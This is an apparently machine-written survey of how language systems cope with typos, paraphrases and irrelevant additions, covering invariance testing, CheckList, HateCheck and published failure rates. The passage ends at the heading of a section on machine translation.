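# Robustness of language systems to paraphrase, typing errors and corrupted input

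## What robustness to altered text means

In natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems for handling text and speech, robustness is the degree to which a system's output stays correct when the form of its input changes and the right answer does not. Researchers measure it by altering an input on purpose and comparing what the system produces before and after. They call such a deliberate change a perturbation. Here is one question in four versions, the original followed by a misspelled one, a paraphrase, and one with an irrelevant sentence in front:

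- How many moons does Mars have?
- How mnay moons deos Mars have?
- What is the number of moons that orbit Mars?
- My sister bought a telescope last week. How many moons does Mars have?

The answer is two each time, and a person who knows it will normally give it. Language systems have long done worse. Researchers have documented question-answering programs, translation systems and dialogue assistants that handled a clean sentence well but failed when a few letters were swapped or the phrasing changed.

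### The invariance condition

Let x be an input, f the system and t a perturbation. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing that a reader needs to find it. For every such t, the system should satisfy

f(t(x)) = f(x).

Translation needs a looser definition of robustness, because a sentence has many good translations and a system may harmlessly choose a different one. The translation of the altered sentence should be about as good as the translation of the original, so q(f(t(x))) ≈ q(f(x)), where q is some measure of quality.

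A system that answers "three" to all four questions about Mars is consistent and meets the condition, but every answer is wrong. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) therefore includes the correct answer in its definition. It measures robustness as the share of altered inputs x′ for which f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the correct answer to x′.

That share depends partly on how good the system was to begin with. A system whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% loses ten points and one that falls from 60% to 59% loses only one, but the first still answers far more of the altered questions correctly. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) defines a model as "collapsing" at the mildest level of alteration that pushes its accuracy below 80% of the model's own score on the unaltered problems.

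The remark about the telescope adds content, so the text no longer means exactly the same thing, but the answer is still two. Wang and colleagues would class it as a change to the semantics that preserves the label, the usual term for the correct answer in a classification task. For robustness, the answer is what matters. Changing "Mars" to "Earth" is a smaller edit, but it should change the answer, and a system that still answered "two" would be failing to respond to a relevant change. CheckList, a testing method from 2020, has separate test types for these two expectations. It is often debatable whether a particular perturbation leaves the answer unchanged.

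The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. The misspelled question about Mars is four single-letter edits away from the original, while the paraphrase shares only a few words with the original. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem with the usual measures of distance between texts, which count substituted, inserted or deleted symbols. It adds a distance based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. However, embedding models differ in which texts they place close together, especially in specialised fields.

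### Kinds of perturbation

Perturbations can alter letters, words, whole sentences or the material around a question. Golsefid started from 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and altered them in six ways that don't change the answer: paraphrase, misspelling and similar corruption, different layouts, irrelevant sentences, long padding, and appended instructions that conflict with the task. Another set of problems had no answer, and the model was supposed to decline to give one.

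Golsefid ran 4,473 such tests on four models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini) and found that the level at which a model collapsed depended on the kind of perturbation. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well, but all four collapsed under conflicting instructions, so a single robustness score would have hidden most of the pattern. None of the four is a leading model of late 2026.

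Tests of robustness to spelling errors can use synthetic noise, which a program inserts, or natural noise, which consists of errors people made when writing. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) used both in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Their programs turned "noise" into "nosie" by swapping two neighbouring letters, into "nisoe" by shuffling all the letters except the first and last, into "iones" by shuffling everything, and into "noide" by replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key. For natural noise, they collected mistakes from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories and essays by learners of Czech, then replaced correct words with these mistakes wherever they had one for the word. Many were errors that a letter-shuffling program would not produce, such as the wrong homophone or verb ending.

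### Tokens and models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, might divide "playing" into "play" and "ing", an example from *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025). The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelled word is often missing from that vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it differently from the correct word, and a typo that a reader barely notices can give the model quite different input.

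Much of the early evidence concerns fine-tuned models. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google first trained it to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. Users then trained it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The resulting model does only that task, and its training included whatever spelling and phrasing those examples contained.

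Prompted language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, need no extra training for each task. The user writes an instruction and the model generates text in reply. Testers usually put each question in a prompt template, a fixed instruction and layout, and they can alter the template as well as the question. They must extract an answer from the reply before they can score it.

### Tasks and scores

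Most robustness experiments draw on a handful of tasks. In question answering about a passage, the system receives a paragraph and a question and picks out the words that answer it. The standard collection is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which uses paragraphs from Wikipedia. Its F1 score gives credit for partial overlap with a reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the system's answer that occur in the reference, recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that the system found, and

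F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "two small moons" and the system answers "two moons", then P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually report it as a percentage.

Duplicate-question detection asks whether two questions, typically from a forum such as Quora, request the same information. Sentiment analysis sorts reviews or messages into positive, negative and sometimes neutral. Both tasks have few possible outputs, so accuracy is an adequate score and the condition f(t(x)) = f(x) applies unchanged. In duplicate detection, paraphrase is both a way of altering the input and what the system has to recognise.

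For translation the older automatic score is BLEU, which counts word sequences that the output shares with a human reference translation. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Researchers multiply the result by 100. For a sense of scale, the systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested scored between about 26 and 43 on clean text. BLEU marks down a good translation that happens to use other words than the reference. COMET, a newer score, comes from a neural network that learned to predict human ratings of translations, and it can give credit for a synonym. COMET also reads the source sentence, so in a robustness test it should receive the clean version, or it will judge the translation against the typing errors.

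A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user complete a task, such as booking a restaurant table, over several turns. Testers check whether it recognised the request, recorded details such as the day and the number of people, and completed the booking. A detail it gets wrong in one turn can cause errors in later turns.

Failure is harder to define when the output is less constrained. Wang and colleagues call robustness "less well defined" for generated text, because there is no fully reliable way to compare two free-form outputs. *LANTERN* (2026) therefore uses two definitions. On multiple-choice questions, a robust model keeps picking the correct option, and in open-ended writing, it should keep the key information and stay on the original task. The second definition requires a person or a program to judge quality, and a mistake in that judgement can look like a failure of the system.

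### Everyday errors, attacks and faulty training data

Everyday errors, such as a mistyped letter or one misread by a scanner, occur independently of the model. To test robustness to them, researchers apply perturbations at random or from records of real errors and report the model's average performance. An adversarial perturbation is one that a person or program found by searching for changes that make the model fail, so tests that use such perturbations measure something closer to worst-case performance.

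Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely even for a good system. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of answering any altered version of a question correctly, and a tester tries ten versions of each question. If the failures are independent, the system gets all ten right on only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the questions. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but an attacker who needs only one failure per question will find one for about 40% of the questions.

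Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much more damage replacements do when an algorithm searches for harmful ones instead of picking them at random. They replaced tokens at randomly chosen positions in Wikipedia text, either with random tokens or with tokens that the attack algorithm HotFlip picked to do the most damage, and compared the models' continuations. With up to 5% of tokens changed, GPT-2's continuation differed from the original by 0.18 after random replacements and 0.25 after chosen ones, on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is entirely different. The chosen replacements did more damage in all six models, at both rates for which they reported the comparison. The models are small (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5), and neither kind of replacement preserves meaning, so the experiment isolates the effect of searching but does not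 estimate how the models would handle harmless edits. The results are a reason to distrust any comparison between a failure rate from an attack and one from random typing errors.

Errors in training data are a separate matter, although translation researchers also call them noise. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added an equal amount of raw web text to a clean German–English training set. A neural system trained on the mixture dropped from 27.2 to 17.3 BLEU, while an older statistical system rose from 24.0 to 25.2. When they inspected 200 sentence pairs from the web data by hand, 41% were not translations of each other and others were in the wrong language. Very little of the trouble was bad spelling. The most harmful fault was German text copied unchanged onto the English side. Adding copied text equal to 5% of the original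 data cut the neural system's score to 17.6, because the system learned to copy its input.

All the test input was clean, so these figures don't measure how a system handles a misspelled question. Errors in training data are easy to confuse with errors in test input because researchers also add misspelled sentences to training data to help systems handle such errors.

### What scrambled letters cost human readers

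Tests with everyday errors usually compare systems with human readers. Belinkov and Bisk, for instance, describe their altered sentences as ones that "humans have no trouble comprehending". The popular evidence that people can read such text is a passage that spread online in September 2003. It begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and claims that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, looked for the research and found none there. The nearest source was a 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at Nottingham.

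Davis also showed that the passage is unusually easy to read. Words of two or three letters cannot change under its rule, many of the swaps are between neighbouring letters, and the text is predictable. A news sentence scrambled by the same rule can be hard to read, as when "manslaughter" becomes "magltheuansr".

Eye-tracking studies put numbers on the cost. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, had thirty students read eighty sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters swapped:

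| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that twenty young and twenty older adults understood altered text but had more difficulty reading it. Comprehension averaged 94% and did not depend on whether the letters were in order. Reading was slower wherever the swap fell, and swaps at the beginning of words slowed the older readers most. The participants knew in advance that some letters might be mixed up, but a chatbot's designers cannot count on such a warning.

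Words with replaced letters are much harder to read than words with swapped ones. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time at least doubled when "problem" became "pncblem" or "problnc", and quadrupled when it became "fyoblem". Comprehension also suffered in every condition except the one with look-alike letters inside the word. Hitting a wrong key replaces a letter, so the 11% figure often quoted in papers on machine robustness is not a fair standard for keyboard errors.

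Scrambling the inner letters of English words destroys very little information. Sperduti and Moreo searched the 1,094,782 distinct words of the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that become indistinguishable once the order of their inner letters is lost, like "form" and "from". They found 1,372, or about 0.12%. Some of these are very common words, so ambiguity arises more often than the percentage suggests, but context nearly always resolves it. When the two researchers hid such a word in 2.55 million sentences, BERT picked the right candidate 96.6% of the time. The rest of each sentence was correctly spelled, which makes the task easier than reading a fully scrambled page.

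Swapped letters disrupt reading more in some languages than in English. Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, showed Hebrew–English bilinguals sentences rapidly, one word at a time, and asked them to repeat what they had seen. Swapped letters had little effect on the readers' performance in English but made it much worse in Hebrew. Velan and Frost attribute this to differences in how the two languages organise their words. A perturbation that is harmless in an English test may therefore need checking with human readers before anyone counts it as meaning-preserving in another language.

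## Behavioural testing with CheckList

CheckList is a method for testing language systems one capability at a time, including how they handle typing errors and rewording. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy* because they thought the usual measure of quality, accuracy on a part of the dataset held back from training, often overestimated how well systems work. The held-back examples tend to have the same biases as the training examples, so a system can do well on them by exploiting those biases and still do badly in use. A single accuracy figure also gives developers little idea of what to fix.

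### Origins in software testing

The method comes from software engineering, where behavioural testing, also known as black-box testing, is routine. Testers give a program inputs and compare its outputs with what they expected, without needing to see the code. This suits commercial language models, whose owners seldom publish the training data or the design, and it lets testers run the same tests on a paid service and a research model.

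Testers need to know the right output for each input, which for text usually means paying people to label examples. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids this problem by comparing a program's outputs with each other. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x, and a tester can check that without knowing what the result should be. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine, which should find more pages for "software" than for "software testing".

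For two inputs, the general form of such a rule is

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Metamorphic testing uses rules which say that if the inputs are related by R_in, the outputs must be related by R_out. The invariance condition f(t(x)) = f(x) is one such rule, in which R_out is equality. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 44 papers that used metamorphic testing on language systems, all from 2018 or later. They extracted 191 different rules, and the most common type requires equal outputs.

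### Capabilities and test types

CheckList users fill in a matrix with a row for each capability the system should have and a column for each type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and opposites), robustness, named entities such as people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The robustness row covers typing errors and irrelevant additions. Other rows also contain meaning-preserving perturbations, such as replacing a word with a synonym or one person's name with another.

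A minimum functionality test, or MFT, is a set of simple labelled examples that checks one behaviour, much as a unit test checks one small part of a program. For a question-answering system, one case might pair the passage "Mary is smarter than John" with the question "Who is the smartest kid?" The examples are deliberately easy, so a system that gets them wrong lacks a basic ability, however well it does on harder text.

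An invariance test, or INV, changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. If a customer writes "no thanks" to an airline and the tester changes it to "no thakns", the predicted sentiment should stay the same. The same applies if the tester replaces Cuba with Canada in a tweet asking an airline to fly there.

In a directional expectation test, or DIR, the tester perturbs an input and expects the output to change in a stated way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. If s(x) is the model's score for positive sentiment, the model fails when

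s(t(x)) − s(x) > 0.1.

The expected output can also be a particular label. For example, if a tester takes two duplicate questions about the population of England and changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the model should label the pair as not duplicates.

Not every cell of the matrix applies to every task. In their sentiment example, Ribeiro and colleagues left the invariance cell for negation empty because inserting "not" normally changes the right answer.

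INV and DIR are both forms of metamorphic testing, so they work on unlabelled text, but a model can pass them with wrong answers. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by running their metamorphic tests on labelled datasets. In about 27% of cases, the model passed the test although its answer to the original input was wrong.

### From a template to a failure rate

Writing hundreds of test sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList's software generates them from templates. One template for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", where the words in braces are slots. Suppose the tester supplies two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). The program combines every choice with every other, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the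 service". All of them are negative. Suppose a sentiment model gets these results:

| | love | like |
|---|---|---|
| didn't | 3 of 3 correct | 0 of 3 correct |
| can't say I | 0 of 3 correct | 0 of 3 correct |

The model fails nine of the twelve cases, a failure rate of 75%. These results are invented, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the cases that Ribeiro and colleagues generated from this template.

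The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows the one combination the model can handle. It also shows that the twelve cases are not all independent. Sentences that differ only in the last word test nearly the same thing, so adding fifty more nouns would reveal little more about negation. The failure rate depends on the words the tester chose, so it does not estimate how often the model misreads negation in ordinary text.

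To help testers think of words, the software includes RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT that can fill in a hidden word. For "I really ___ the flight" it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists. The software also has ready-made lists of names, cities and nationalities, and functions that perturb existing text, for instance by swapping neighbouring letters.

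### Results on typing errors, links and paraphrases

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on three commercial sentiment services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on research models based on BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned the research models for sentiment on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and for duplicate detection on question pairs from Quora. A larger BERT model answered questions from SQuAD. For the sentiment perturbations, they used real, unlabelled tweets to airlines.

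Sentiment models return a probability with each label, and a tiny shift near the boundary between two labels can change the label. The researchers therefore counted a case as a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. For BERT and RoBERTa, they treated a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. If a typing error moved a tweet from 0.69 (positive) to 0.64 (neutral), the model would pass because the shift was small. A move from 0.95 to 0.75 would also pass because the label stayed positive, but a move from 0.69 to 0.55 would fail. The failure rates are therefore somewhat lower than the share of labels that changed.

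These are the failure rates for the robustness row of the matrix, in percent:

| Task | Perturbation | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Swap two neighbouring letters | INV | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Sentiment | Add random links and user handles | INV | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Duplicate questions | Swap two neighbouring letters | INV | – | – | – | 18.2 | 12.0 |
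| Duplicate questions | Pair a question with its paraphrase | DIR | – | – | – | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| SQuAD | Swap two neighbouring letters in the question | INV | – | – | – | 11.6 | – |
| SQuAD | Add an irrelevant sentence to the passage | INV | – | – | – | 9.8 | – |

A single swap of letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of sentiment predictions, depending on the model. Random links and handles changed more predictions than typing errors did in all five sentiment models, although a string such as "@pi9QDK" carries no information about a flight. Changing a place name, one of the named-entity tests, altered 20.8% of the Google model's predictions.

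In the paraphrase test, the model had to recognise a question and its rewording as duplicates, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" BERT missed 69.0% of such pairs and RoBERTa 25.0%. These failures are more serious than the sensitivity to typing errors because recognising duplicates is the task itself.

The same models scored very well on benchmarks, with 91.1% accuracy for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa on the Quora pairs, and an F1 of 93.2 for the SQuAD model. The abridged *Beyond Accuracy* (2021) describes the models as surpassing human accuracy on both tasks. Yet a single swap changed 18.2% of BERT's predictions about duplicate questions, about twice the share that it got wrong on the benchmark. Some of those changes may have corrected wrong answers, but if BERT was about as accurate on the tested pairs as on the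 benchmark, it made too few errors for corrections to account for more than about half of the changes.

### Negation and word order

Failures on other capabilities were much more common. Each row here gives an example from one sentiment test and the failure rates on the whole test, in percent:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
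| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

This was hard to predict from the benchmark results. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain some form of negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%.

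Word order caused similar trouble in duplicate detection. Ribeiro and colleagues paired questions such as "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?", which have the same meaning. BERT failed 99.6% of these cases and RoBERTa failed all of them. RoBERTa also failed when equivalent questions were active and passive, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", labelling 98.6% of pairs as different. When the passive version reversed the meaning, as in "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", it labelled every pair as duplicates. RoBERTa therefore failed almost every case in both active-passive tests, although a model that always gave the same answer would have passed one of them.

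The tests differ too much for these numbers to show that negation is ten times as hard for a model as a typing error. The typing errors fell at random places in real tweets, often in words that hardly affect the sentiment. The negation sentences came from templates that put the difficulty in every case, and cases from one template tend to pass or fail together. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to publish tests with high failure rates. It is safer to conclude that a model can cope with most single typing errors and still lack a basic ability, and that a tester who only introduced misspellings would not discover this.

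Some of the worst failure rates are explained by the lack of a neutral label in the training data. In a test of neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian," BERT failed 94.6% of cases and RoBERTa 81.8%. Both were fine-tuned on SST-2, which has only positive and negative labels, so neither had seen a neutral example during fine-tuning, and the researchers treated middling probabilities as neutral. The commercial services, which have a neutral label, failed between 0% and 7.6% of cases on the same test.

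### The two user studies

To find out whether CheckList would help people other than its inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues first spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of bug reports from customers. During the session it thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags that run words together ("#ILoveYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

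This is encouraging, but it is closer to a testimonial than an experiment. The researchers did not report the number of bugs, had no comparison group, and helped write the code. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft.

The second study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group of six received no guidance, another received short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third received the descriptions and the template software. Participants rated the severity of each failure they found on a five-point scale. The last row counts bugs rated 3 or higher, meaning they were at least worth investigating and fixing.

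| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both descriptions and templates found almost three times as many serious bugs as people without guidance. Most of the gain came from the descriptions. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases by forty but uncovered less than one additional serious bug per person, a difference too small to establish with six people per group. Participants without guidance mostly tested typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, and never tested negation or the order of events.

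A new participant who had written no tests rated the bugs again and reached nearly the same totals, so the result does not depend on people overrating their own discoveries. Because time was short, however, everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The experiment supports the list of capabilities as a memory aid, but it did not test whether the method helps people find invariance failures.

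### What CheckList leaves out

Passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. In the fairness tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, the commercial services always correctly classified sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. The researchers concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests."

Test writers also decide what to look for. The list of capabilities makes oversights less likely, but it reflects its creators' ideas of what might go wrong, and they present it as a starting point. The Microsoft team wanted to add a capability for texts of different lengths. The method also doesn't cover problems such as wrong labels in the training data or worst-case performance under deliberate attack. A developer could also train a model on the tests used to evaluate it, which would make a pass mean even less.

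### HateCheck

Later researchers tried to make the choice of tests less arbitrary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite for systems that detect hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. From this they listed 59 candidate behaviours and kept 29 for which they could write cases with an undisputed label. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

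They also checked their labels. Five of ten trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 cases, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The researchers deleted the other 22 cases and all cases made from the same templates, which left 3,728. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, such as a complaint that quotes an insult.

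Five of the tests alter the spelling of hateful messages. The following table gives accuracy, in percent, for two BERT models fine-tuned on different collections of tweets and for Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit:

| Hateful text | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion, normal spelling | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
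| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Digits or symbols in place of letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |

The altered messages do not exactly match those in the first row, so the differences only roughly measure how much the spelling changes lowered accuracy. The differences are still large, especially for added spaces and substituted digits, which are more often attempts to get past a filter than typing errors. Negation was again harder. On harmless sentences that deny a hateful one, such as "No [group] deserves to die", the BERT models were right about 12% of the time and Perspective 3.8%.

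A fourth system, SiftNinja, scored 100% on several tests of harmless text because it labelled almost everything harmless. It caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases. This is a good reason to compare the results of each test with those of its opposite.

### Versions in other languages

CheckList's templates work less well outside English. Its software can choose the right article for "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) explains that the software cannot make several words agree with each other, as many languages require. For example, changing the noun in one slot may require a different ending on the adjective in another.

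Translators can work around some of this by hand. For *XTREME-R* (2021), a multilingual benchmark, they translated templates and word lists totalling about 550 words into 49 languages. The Russian version needed 1,043 words because they had to write additional templates. Some sentences were still awkward, which may cause failures unrelated to the capability being tested.

*Multilingual CheckList* (2022) describes a more automated way to create Hindi templates than translating the English ones by hand or having people write new ones from scratch. A program fills in the English templates, translates the resulting sentences into Hindi and extracts Hindi templates from the translations. People then correct or delete the bad templates.

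*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases, a total given in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Each language has 27 tests, except Mandarin, which has 25. The creators dropped the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They also had to redesign the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet, so scores on these tests are not quite comparable between Mandarin and Spanish, for example.

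### Tests written by language models

Ribeiro returned to the problem of thinking up tests in 2022, when he and Scott Lundberg created AdaTest. A language model proposes new test cases, a person judges them, and the model uses that feedback to propose more. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that users found bugs five to ten times more effectively with AdaTest. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version that lets the user organise tests into a tree of topics. In one example, an auditor wrote six sentences about jobs in sanitation and found that a sentiment model wrongly classified four of them as negative.

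A model that passes its tests can still fail on the concepts they cover. AdaTest's creators took six CheckList concepts on which a duplicate-question model failed and added training examples until further failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) then applied a different search tool, CoDev, to the repaired model and quickly found about five more kinds of failure for each concept.

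In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a language model generates a large and varied set of sentences, the program picks out a difficult subset, and people look for patterns in the failures. Users can therefore start from failures that have already occurred, whereas with CheckList they have to guess a weakness before they can test for it. A person still has to confirm that each pattern is real.

Automatically generated tests can be wrong, however. *AEON* (2022) reports that many test cases from existing generators caused false alarms because they changed the meaning of the original or read unnaturally. The rate of false alarms depends on the method. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) reports a precision of about 95.7% for its own generator, meaning that roughly one in 23 reported failures was false.

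Cho and colleagues had many more false alarms in the largest experiment of this kind. They implemented 36 of their 191 rules and ran about 560,000 tests on a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. A language model carried out the more complicated perturbations. The average failure rate was 18%, with GPT-4 lowest at 14%. The researchers inspected more than 900 failures by hand and judged only 62% to be genuine. Some perturbations had changed the text too much, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases the scoring program marked two replies as different when they meant the same thing. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents their testing program, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task.

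One of the 36 rules was a control that left the input unchanged. It still produced a failure rate of 10%, presumably because the models sometimes answer differently on a second run and the scoring program makes mistakes. Changing the capitalisation also gave 10%, and adding an irrelevant sentence at the end gave 11%, so neither seems to have done much harm. Keyboard errors gave 21% and paraphrases 17%. The mix of tasks varied between rules, so simply subtracting the control's rate is unreliable, but a good part of the failures after typing errors would probably have occurred without them. The original CheckList experiments were less affected by this problem, because a fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same output for the same input.

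By 2026 the approach had spread from single sentences to whole applications. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) cites CheckList as a forerunner of the tests that a company might require a system to pass before release. It recommends combining several grading methods, since language models used as graders have biases, such as a preference for long answers. *AdaT²* (October 2026) automatically writes boundary tests for conversational agents in airline, retail, telecom and banking settings. These tests check how an agent behaves on either side of a limit in the company's policy. To judge the tests directly, which the CheckList user studies did not do, its evaluation plan includes planting faults in the policies and counting how many the tests catch.

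### Results for newer models

Nobody appears to have published a leading 2026 model's scores on the original CheckList suites. The closest substitute is a study by Racharak and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on CheckList's categories using 50 chat messages for sentiment and 50 yes-or-no questions. They wrote most of the perturbations by hand and used a script to swap neighbouring letters.

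Given only the question, GPT-4o passed 86% of the tests with swapped letters and 66% of those with negation, while Gemini passed 72% and 60%. Adding background facts raised the pass rates for swapped letters to 94% for GPT-4o and 92% for Gemini, but Gemini still passed only 64% of the negation tests. Negation was harder than swapped letters, as in 2020. In one case, when the script changed "sclerosis" to "scleorsis", Gemini reversed its answer about whether the US military academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis.

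With 50 cases per test, each case counts for two percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. Several perturbations are also questionable. Swapping letters turned "I'm so tired" into "I'm so tried", where "tried" is a real word with another meaning, and a question about finding a penguin in Miami became one about finding it "quickly". Some supposed failures may therefore be reasonable responses to an input whose meaning had changed.

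HateCheck has a better record of reuse. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o mini correctly classified 98.7% of its English cases and between 93.3% and 98.5% of the cases in versions for Singapore's languages. Perspective classified 76.6% of the English cases correctly in 2020. The paper doesn't break the results down by test, but an error rate of 1.3% on 3,728 cases comes to about 48 errors. The five spelling tests contain 760 cases, so even if every error had fallen in those tests, GPT-4o mini would have classified about 94% of the misspelled messages correctly. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the model may have seen some of the cases in training.

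Other models do much worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three open models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 had low error rates on hateful messages with added spaces (7.8%) and substituted characters (5.9%), while Mistral's were 33.0% and 27.0%. But Llama-3 also misclassified 93.8% of the harmless messages that quote hate speech to condemn it. A model that labels text as hateful this readily will also catch most misspelled hate speech, so its low error rates on altered spelling are weak evidence of robustness.

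*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages and includes more recent models. In one set of cases, OpenAI's o3 recognised 93% of expressions of strong negative emotion and 97% of hateful messages containing profanity, but only 29% of those containing slurs. All twelve models compared scored below 50% on the messages with slurs. The models may have failed to recognise the local words, or some of the labels may be debatable. It is unclear from the overall scores which explanation is right.

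## Misspelled and scrambled text in machine translation

Translation is a harder test of how systems cope with bad spelling than sentiment classification, because a translation system has to carry over nearly every word. Each word it fails to recognise can leave a gap or a mistake in the output, whereas a sentiment classifier can ignore most of the words in a tweet and still choose the right label. In the late 2010s, some of the most alarming results on misspelled text came from translation.

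### Belinkov and Bisk's experiment

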